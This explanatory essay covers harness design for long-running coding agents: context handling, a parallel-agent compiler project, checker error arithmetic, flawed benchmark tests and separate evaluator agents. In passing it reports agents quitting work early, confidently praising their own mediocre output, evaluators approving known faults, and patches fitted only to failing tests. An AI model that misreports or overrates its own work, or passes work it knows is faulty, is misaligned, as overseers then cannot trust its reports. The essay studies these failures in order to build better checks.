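A reset gives the model a clean start but loses anything missing from the handoff record. Compaction needs no handoff, because the harness writes the summary as it goes, but the summary leaves things out and can drift from what happened. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* explains why compaction wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As that model approached what it took to be its context limit, it began to wrap up its work too early, a habit Anthropic calls context anxiety. Compaction shortened the history but kept the same session going, and the habit could persist. A reset removed the history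 altogether. Prabaker and Wilson say that Sonnet 4.5 tracked its token use and approaching limit more closely than earlier models had, which may have caused the habit.

When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up early. The resets now only added delay, tokens and complexity, and *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them dead weight. Anthropic dropped them from its next harness, which separated planning, building and evaluation, and relied on compaction within one continuous session. In the talk, however, Prabaker attributes context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and says it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The talk is probably wrong on this point, since both of Anthropic's written accounts say the problem had gone by Opus 4.5, but all three are recollections of internal experiments without published measurements. A team can check any model by reading transcripts of long runs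 and looking for work that stops short near the context limit.

Opus 4.5 could work without resets, but it still needed structure, since it had failed to build a copy of claude.ai from a broad prompt. Anthropic kept dividing the work into single features until Opus 4.6, which built a music program without that division in a session that stayed coherent for over two hours. The agents still shared files on disk.

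Both methods discard information before anyone knows whether a later step will need it. Anthropic's hosted service avoids this by keeping a complete log of the session outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of the log, for example to reread what led up to an edit. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last recorded event.

### Sixteen agents building a compiler

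When several agents work on one project at the same time, a new session also has to find out what the others are doing. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes such a project from February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. The agents had no internet access. Each ran in its own container, in an endless loop like Huntley's that started a new session whenever the last one ended.

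No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a shared folder called `current_tasks`. In the simplified version shown in slides from UT Austin, the agent commits the claim file and sends it to the shared copy of the project through git, the version-control system. Git rejects changes from an agent that hasn't fetched the latest version. If two agents claim the same task, the slower one has to fetch first, finds the other's claim and picks another task.

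After finishing a task, each agent fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, sent the result back and deleted its claim. Agents often changed the same lines, and Claude resolved these conflicts itself. Osmani reports that in earlier experiments with shared file locks, agents got stuck or wasted time waiting for each other. Carlini's agents had less reason to wait, because an agent whose claim failed could take another task if one was available.

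The agents ran out of separate tasks when they tried to compile Linux, the operating system. Before that, each agent could work on a different one of hundreds of failing tests, but compiling Linux was one large job. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the selected files weren't the problem. If it failed, the script moved some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler handled both, and finding those pairs took a further search.

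Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. Near the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones, so he introduced a CI pipeline and stricter rules to stop commits that broke working code. Because each session started fresh with limited context, the test scripts printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file. They put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could search for it. Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell whether its own change had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered everything.

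The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler has 100,000 lines, passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build Linux for three processor families. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The compiler calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

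## Choosing a checker and allowing for its errors

Carlini's agents used test suites to check whether each piece of the compiler worked, and every unattended loop relies on some checker. A checker can pass work that is wrong, called a false acceptance, or fail work that is right, called a false rejection. In a loop that retries after each failure, a false rejection leads to another attempt, while a false acceptance ends the loop and sends the wrong work to whoever asked for it.

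### What each kind of checker can see

| Checker | What it can judge | Typical cost | How it accepts wrong work | How it rejects right work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or linter | Whether code obeys the language's rules and a list of fixed patterns | Seconds, or minutes for a large build | The code is well formed but does the wrong thing | A linter flags a harmless pattern |
| Test suite | Behaviour on the inputs someone chose | Seconds to hours | The fault appears only on other inputs | The test expects one particular solution |
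| Benchmark | One measured quantity, such as speed | Minutes, often repeated | A lucky run, or a gain that breaks something unmeasured | An unlucky run |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows | Seconds to minutes, plus the work of writing the proof formally | The theorem isn't the one the person meant | The check runs out of time |
| Model judge | Whether the change seems to meet the request | Cents | The work looks plausible | The model imagines a fault or invents a requirement |
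| Person | Purpose, upkeep and whether the work is worth having | Minutes to hours of attention | The reviewer is in a hurry | Reviewers differ in taste |

Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* compares how well deterministic tools and model judges catch common agent failures. The tools reliably find duplicate code, missing test coverage and style violations. Model judges catch some of the redundant tests and over-engineered solutions that the tools miss. Neither reliably detects when the agent has misdiagnosed the problem, misunderstood its instructions or added an unnecessary feature.

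### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a loop makes attempts until the checker accepts one. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *s* the chance that the checker accepts right work and *f* the chance that it accepts wrong work. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability *ps*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The sum of these is the chance that any one attempt ends the loop, which gives two formulas:

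```
share of accepted work that is right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)
mean number of attempts              = 1 / (ps + (1 − p)f)
```

The second works like throwing a die, where a six has a chance of 1/6 and takes six throws on average.

| *p* | *s* | *f* | Mean attempts | Share of accepted work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 9.6 | 91% |
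| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 7.1 | 36% |

The first two rows have the same checker. If the worker is right half the time, nine in ten accepted results are right. But if the worker is right only one time in ten, the checker receives nine wrong attempts for every right one and accepts about as many wrong results as right ones.

The ratio of right to wrong among accepted results is easier to work out by hand. It equals *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *s*/*f*. At *p* = 0.1, the ratio before checking is 1 to 9. The checker in the second row multiplies it by 9.5, giving 9.5 to 9. Reaching 90% right, or 9 to 1, requires a multiplier of 81, so *f* must be about 0.012 or less if *s* stays at 0.95.

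The last row shows that false rejections also lower the share, because each one sends correct work back and gives the worker another chance to produce wrong work that passes. With a proof checker, *f* is zero, at least for the theorem as written, so false rejections only add attempts.

The first formula doesn't contain the number of attempts, so a larger budget can't raise the share. A cap on attempts only changes how many tasks end with nothing. With the second row's figures and a cap of five, the chance that the checker rejects every attempt is 0.815⁵, or 36%. About 33% of tasks end with correct work accepted and 31% with wrong work accepted. If *f* falls to 0.01, 58% of tasks end with nothing, 39% with correct work and fewer than 4% with wrong work. More tasks end with correct work because fewer false acceptances stop a run before the worker finds the answer.

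Requiring a noisy check to pass several times in a row reduces false passes but increases false failures. The search goal described earlier required three consecutive benchmark runs below the limit. If a search that is slightly too slow passes a single run 20% of the time, it passes three in a row 0.8% of the time. If a search that is fast enough passes a single run 95% of the time, it passes three in a row 86% of the time. These figures assume that the runs' errors are independent. If the first run fills a cache that the other two read from, the repeats add much less evidence.

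### When attempts are not alike

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that the three rates never change. Tasks usually differ in difficulty, and this alone can make the formulas inaccurate. Suppose the worker is right 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, so its average is 50%, as in the first row of the table. With one attempt per task, 90% of accepted work is right. If the loop retries until every task has an accepted result, only 75% of accepted work is right, because the extra attempts go mostly to the hard tasks, where only 51% of acceptances are right.

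Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this effect in real data in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They collected at least 200 answers from each model to each short Python problem in the HumanEval benchmark, used the benchmark's own tests as the checker, and then judged the accepted answers with a much longer test suite. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong answers among those the checker accepted. Some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. These models are now old, but the same limit would apply to any worker that produces wrong answers the benchmark's own tests miss.

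Their formal model divides tasks into easy and hard. They estimated that 58% of tasks were easy for Llama 3.1 8B, with an 87% chance of a right answer, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The checker accepted all right answers and 25% of wrong ones. With these values, 84% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right. A rejection is evidence that the task is hard, so the share that are right falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, after which accepted answers remain more likely to be wrong than right.

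Whether another attempt is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. If accepting right work gains 1 and accepting wrong work loses *C*, an attempt produces a net gain on average only when *ps* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fC*, even if computing is free. In the second row of the table, the break-even *C* is about 1.06. Cutting *f* to 0.01 raises it to 10.6. When Stroebl and colleagues set the loss from a wrong answer at four times the gain from a right one, five or fewer attempts were best for all four models they plotted. When wrong answers did little harm, the best number was much higher for some model families, since their false acceptances increased more slowly.

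Most agent loops also return the checker's findings to the worker, which changes the rates. Feedback can raise *p*, because an error message often points to the fault. It can also raise *f*, if the worker fixes the code only for the input used in the failed test and leaves the fault for other inputs.

Retries add less risk of a false acceptance when wrong attempts are correlated. If the worker has misread the request, *p* is effectively zero, and a checker with *f* = 0.10 has a 41% chance of accepting one of five independent wrong attempts. But if the worker submits the same wrong patch five times, a deterministic test suite returns the same result each time, so the chance stays at 10% and the retries neither help nor add risk.

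### Right answers that fail the tests

Much of the evidence on how often tests are wrong comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. Two sets of hidden tests then check the patch. One set fails on the old code and passes with a correct fix, and the other checks that unrelated features still work. Experts screened the tasks for unfair tests before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

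OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

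One of the problems is to add Python's type hints to diagrams made by the tool pylint. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working patch that uses another name fails before any test runs. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematics function, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time.

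The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and these are more likely to have faulty tests. But it amounts to 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 even if all the others are sound, and well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated.

For tasks like these, *s* is close to zero for most correct solutions, so a loop would use up its whole budget without success. This is less of a problem on real projects when the worker can read the tests, because it can see the import line and use the expected name.

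OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Investigating agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and labelled 200 as broken. Engineers also reviewed them and labelled 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

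The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. False acceptances are also easier to overlook, because nobody investigates a task that appears to have succeeded.

### Wrong answers that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false acceptances directly. They strengthened the tests for about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

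The 19.78% is the share of accepted work that was wrong, which differs from *f*. If the stronger tests are always correct, the top agent was right on 62.2% of tasks and wrong on 37.8%. The original tests accepted wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks, so *f*, the share of wrong patches they accepted, was 16.6/37.8, or about 0.44. Most accepted patches were right because the agent was usually right. If a worker were right only one time in ten and *f* stayed the same, only about 20% of accepted work would be right, even if the tests never rejected a right patch. A weaker worker's mistakes may be easier to catch, though, so *f* has to be measured for each pairing of worker and checker.

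Tests written to catch wrong answers do better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses problems from programming contests, whose organisers design tests to defeat faulty solutions. It reports that the official judge at LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, rejected four (1.85%) of 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference answer. Contest problems are small and exactly specified, so an ordinary project is unlikely to achieve such a low error rate.

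Many loops use tests that a model wrote during the run. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, using the official tests to label each patch right or wrong. It excluded tasks for which most models could easily write tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of right ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 86% of wrong patches and accepted 67% of right ones.

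If a worker is right half the time, these rates mean that about 81% of the patches accepted by GPT-5.6 Sol's tests are right, compared with 83% for Opus 5's. The Opus 5 tests also need fewer attempts, about 2.5 on average compared with 3.2. A checker that rejects more wrong work isn't necessarily better if it also rejects much more right work.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests had both errors. The issue concerned a setting in Caddy, a web server, that lists several network addresses. Unlike the official tests, this test didn't check the order of the addresses, and it required an error when the setting was empty. Lu and colleagues point out that the issue specifies neither behaviour. Some differences between two test suites therefore come from gaps in the request, which the person who wrote it has to fill.

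### Model judges behind a test suite

A model judge often runs after the tests, to catch what they miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 were right according to the SWE-ABS tests' labels, which the researchers corrected afterwards. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the hidden tests.

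Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. The smaller Haiku 5.5 accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high effort. An average review cost about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku.

Across all the settings, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected right ones in 27 of 315, which gives *f* = 0.59 and *s* = 0.91. The researchers found that the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Adding a reviewer with these average rates would raise the share of accepted patches that are right from 83% to 89%. This *f* is probably higher than for unfiltered work, because the tests had already removed the wrong patches that are easiest to catch. Multiplying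 the error rates of two checkers, as if they failed independently, would therefore overstate the pair's accuracy.

The labels are also disputable, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Accepting some of those patches may therefore have been reasonable. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness that includes this kind of review, but they conclude that no setting they tried is a strong gate.

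Model judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on short programs and found that they often rejected correct code when judging it against its specification. More elaborate prompts made this worse. In several settings, one model accepted almost no buggy code but rejected more of the correct code. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and let them run the code. These choices may explain why their reviewers rejected so few correct patches.

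### What maintainers would merge

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were deciding whether to merge them (METR, 2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

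The reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the issue, so the result is hard to compare with the 19.78% from SWE-ABS, which counts only incorrect behaviour. A team that wants code it can merge defines "right" more strictly, which makes *p* lower and *f* higher for the same worker and tests.

To measure the inconsistency, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. Taken literally, this puts *s* for an expert reviewer at 0.68, but the maintainers were reviewing old issues without their usual CI tools, and a project's standards can change. Many of the disagreements concerned finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

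METR found that the tests rejected few valid patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one of those issues. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined only problems that a model often failed. However, 27 issues are too few to establish the rate of false rejections.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR says that better prompting or feedback might solve many of the problems. A loop could supply that feedback, but only if its checker can detect the problems the maintainers objected to.

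### Reviewers with limited time

People can judge things that no test covers, but their attention doesn't grow with the number of patches. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

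The company coped mostly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show whether they did.

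The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes stayed flat. He and colleagues note that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient. The flat revert rate is better evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't capture undiscovered defects or code that has become harder to maintain. The data come from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so others may see different results.

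Open-source projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents don't account for the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without an explicit review.

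Better automated checks can save some of this attention. Suppose a worker makes 100 attempts and ten are right. A person checking all of them reads ten patches for each right one. If tests with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10 run first, the person reads about 18 or 19 patches, of which 9.5 are right on average. Cutting *f* to 0.01 leaves about ten to read, almost all of them right, and the reviewer can use the time saved to judge whether each change is worth having.

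### Measuring a checker before relying on it

A team can estimate its own *s* by running the checker on past changes that have held up well. To estimate *f*, it needs to run the checker on faulty work. Böckeler recommends mutation testing, in which a tool puts small faults in the code and counts how many the tests catch. This also helps a team tell whether a checker never fires because the code is good or because the checker can't detect the faults, a question that *Harness engineering for coding agent users* leaves open.

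Showing that *f* is low takes many samples. If a checker rejects all of *n* independent wrong samples, the upper 95% confidence limit for *f* is about 3/*n*, so *f* could still be 0.06 after fifty samples with no false acceptance. With a worker at *p* = 0.1, *f* must be about 0.012 for 90% of accepted patches to be right, and confirming that would take about 250 samples, all rejected. Artificial faults may be cruder than an agent's real mistakes, so wrong patches from the same worker make better samples.

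Having a person read a random sample of accepted work is often simpler, and it estimates the share that is right without needing *p*, *s* or *f*. If six of 30 accepted changes are wrong, the best estimate of the share that is wrong is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%. The person should also read some rejected attempts, because in the logs a faulty test looks the same as a worker that can't do the task. The pylint test, for example, fails working patches that don't use a name the task never stated.

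## Separating the checker from the worker

The easiest model judge to set up is the worker itself. When it reports that it has finished, the harness sends one more message asking it to look for mistakes. Anthropic found that agents tend to respond by confidently praising their work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can check the agent's judgment.

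A self-review has the same weakness as the worker's report, because both come from the context that produced the work. If the worker justified a shortcut to itself, that justification is still in the context during the review. A separate checker can start without that context, but it can still make the same mistakes for other reasons, especially if it runs on the same model.

### Early research on self-correction

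In 2023, several groups tried to improve a model's answers with its own criticism. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. In one example, the model commented that a program adding the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time was slow, and its rewrite used the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. Several tasks, such as replying in a conversation, had no single right answer, and people or GPT-4 chose the version they preferred.

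On school mathematics problems, the gain was at most 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good". When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure another model writes a short note on what went wrong. The actor receives the latest few notes when it tries again. Reflexion solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Its evaluator often relied on more than a model's opinion. For programming, it ran tests that the model had written, and for questions based on Wikipedia, it compared each answer with the correct one.

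Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much such outside information contributes. They had GPT-4 answer 200 school mathematics problems, then review each answer and try again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never reconsidered an answer that was already right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

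| GPT-4's answers | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|
| First answer | 191 (95.5%) |
| After one round of self-review | 183 (91.5%) |
| After two rounds of self-review | 178 (89.0%) |
| Up to two rounds, stopping once the answer is right | 195 (97.5%) |

GPT-4 fixed four of its nine mistakes when guided by the correct answers, though some of these fixes may have been lucky second attempts. Without that guidance, it ended with 13 fewer correct answers than it started with. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. A review that adds no new information relies only on the model's own judgement, whereas a failed test can contradict that judgement.

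Huang and colleagues also found that some of the earlier gains came from weak starting prompts. One *Self-Refine* task was to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback instructions described this task more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the fuller description in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, compared with 67.0 for *Self-Refine* after revision. Self-review then lowered the score to 75.1.

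A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but the model still has to work out why. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave models the error message from a failed test and asked them to explain the fault and repair it. They compared this with using the same number of attempts to write new programs. For GPT-4, ten programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 5% higher than 20 new programs, while two programs with ten repairs each did 3% worse than 22 new ones. GPT-4's explanations were a weak point. When human programmers explained the faults instead, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

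### The same error under another name

These experiments don't show whether a model misses its errors because it can't recognise them or because they are its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message.

Tsui measures a model's blind spot by dividing its accuracy after its own error by its accuracy after the user's error, then subtracting the result from 1. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without reasoning training. A model with that blind spot that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%. Tsui attributes the gap to training data with few examples of writers correcting their mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind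 spot by 89.3%, so a change of prompt can recover much of the model's ability to correct itself without a second agent.

But Tsui had inserted these errors deliberately, and many were easy to spot. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made naturally and left uncorrected when those mistakes were presented as someone else's. Presenting work as someone else's therefore helps a model catch some errors, but the model may lack the knowledge to recognise many of the others.

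### Checks the worker didn't think of

In newer research, the checker has tools as well as a fresh context. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They cite the work by Huang and by Olausson, along with *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, as evidence that gains from self-correction depend on the quality of the feedback and the cost of extra attempts. They compared having the worker recheck itself with using a critic, a separate model that starts with a fresh context and returns its findings for repair. Rechecking raised average accuracy in most of the designs tested, but the critic generally achieved more for its cost.

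Two of their cases show how the critic helped. In one, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in lines of a server log. It tested the pattern and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. In the other, Qwen3.7-Max had rewritten a COBOL program in Python, and its own checks all passed. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result, and the Python version broke the record's layout by writing a minus sign, which the original format leaves out. Both workers fixed their errors and passed the benchmark's tests.

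Both workers had run tests, but only for the cases they had thought of. Zhang and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate their results. They also describe a MiniMax run on the same log task that needed no critic. In that run, the harness did not accept the work as complete, and the worker went back and found the fault in the pattern.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published one of the more detailed descriptions of a separate checker. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) credits the design to Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. The system began as a way to improve the design of web pages. A generator agent built a page, and an evaluator agent scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. With these criteria, the evaluator judged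 whether a page followed stated principles, which Claude could do more consistently than judge whether the page was beautiful.

Rajasekaran gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, then ran 5 to 15 rounds for each page. Scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran often preferred a page from a middle round to the last one. The criteria also shaped the designs in unexpected ways, such as when a phrase calling the best designs "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

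The version for building whole applications added a planner and divided the work into sprints, each covering one feature. Anthropic describes the process:

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical choices, because a mistake there would spread through everything built on it.
2. The generator proposes what it will build in the next sprint and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a sprint contract.
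3. The generator builds the feature, reviews its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets software control a browser. It also tests the server's interfaces and the contents of the database.
5. The evaluator grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed findings.

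The agents communicate through files. One writes a proposal or findings, and the other reads them and replies in the same file or a new one.

The contract defines what counts as finished before the generator writes any code. Without it, the evaluator would have to derive its tests from a deliberately general specification after seeing what the generator had built, and might accept whatever was there. Each criterion has its own threshold, so a good score in one area can't hide a failure in another. For example, a sprint that scores 9, 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 averages 7.5, but fails if the threshold for each criterion is 6. Both agents can still agree on the wrong test if the specification is flawed or the evaluator misreads it.

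The contracts were detailed. In a run that built a program for making video games, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. *Harness design for long-running application development* lists three criteria from that run that the evaluator marked as failed:

| Contract criterion | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with the selected tile | Tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended |
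| The user can select and delete a character's starting point | The delete key needed two values to be set, but clicking set only one |
| The user can reorder animation frames through the server's interface | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

The finding about the delete key included the file, the line and a corrected condition, so the generator could act on it without investigating further.

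### The game-maker comparison

To see what the extra agents added, Rajasekaran gave the same short request to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The request was for a program to make retro two-dimensional games, with a level editor, a tool for drawing characters and a mode for playing the games. According to *Harness design for long-running application development*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200.

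The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its central feature didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input, because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. In the harness's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, though a character that jumped onto a platform sank into it, and one level had a wall too high to jump over.

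This is a single comparison, judged by the person who designed the harness and knew which run had produced which program. It can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the runs also differed in planning: the planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints and had read Anthropic's instructions on visual design. It also doesn't show whether spending the same $200 on 22 single-agent runs would have produced a playable game. Still, an evaluator that presses the keys should notice immediately when nothing in the game moves.

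A later run suggests that the evaluator itself is a small part of the expense. In that run, Opus 4.6 built a music program without sprints, so the evaluator tested the program only after each long stretch of building. The evaluator's three passes cost $10.39 of the $124.70 total, or about 8%. The two rounds of further building that followed its findings cost $42.77. Among other things, the evaluator had found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on without capturing any sound.

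### Tuning the evaluator

The evaluator wasn't useful in early runs. Rajasekaran watched it find real faults, conclude they were unimportant and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from a person's and rewrote the prompt to address them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in features it could reach only through several others. Anthropic reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work, possibly because instructions can make the evaluator more sceptical without also making the generator hesitant.

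However, a more elaborate prompt can also make a model reject more correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rejected about 75% of the correct programs in one benchmark when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and more than 88% when it also had to give reasons. Someone who reads only the logs of work that the evaluator wrongly approved will keep making the prompt stricter without noticing how much good work it now rejects. It is safer to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections after each revision, using examples that weren't used to write the prompt.

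### Four kinds of separation

A checker can be separate from the worker in four ways, and each removes a different source of error.

| Separation | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh context | The worker's reasoning and earlier assumptions | Errors that come from the model's training |
| A different model | Errors particular to the worker's model | Errors that many models make |
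| Its own access to the running work | Dependence on the worker's account | Faults in cases that the checker doesn't try |
| Different instructions | The aim of completing the task | A tendency to approve, or a misreading of the request |

A harness can have some of these without the others. For example, the evaluator behind Claude Code's `/goal` command is a separate model but cannot access the work directly. Anthropic's evaluator for whole applications could operate the application it was judging, but in the first version of that harness the evaluator and the worker ran on the same model, Opus 4.5.

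**Fresh context.** Anthropic recommends using a second agent for code review because an agent with a fresh context is less biased and isn't influenced by the main agent's reasoning. It is less clear whether the reviewer should see that reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave a critic the task and the worker's changes, with or without a full record of the worker's steps. The record helped on Terminal-Bench, had mixed effects on SWE-bench Verified and made results worse on visual tasks. It also raised the cost of the critic by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks, so they recommend leaving it out by default.

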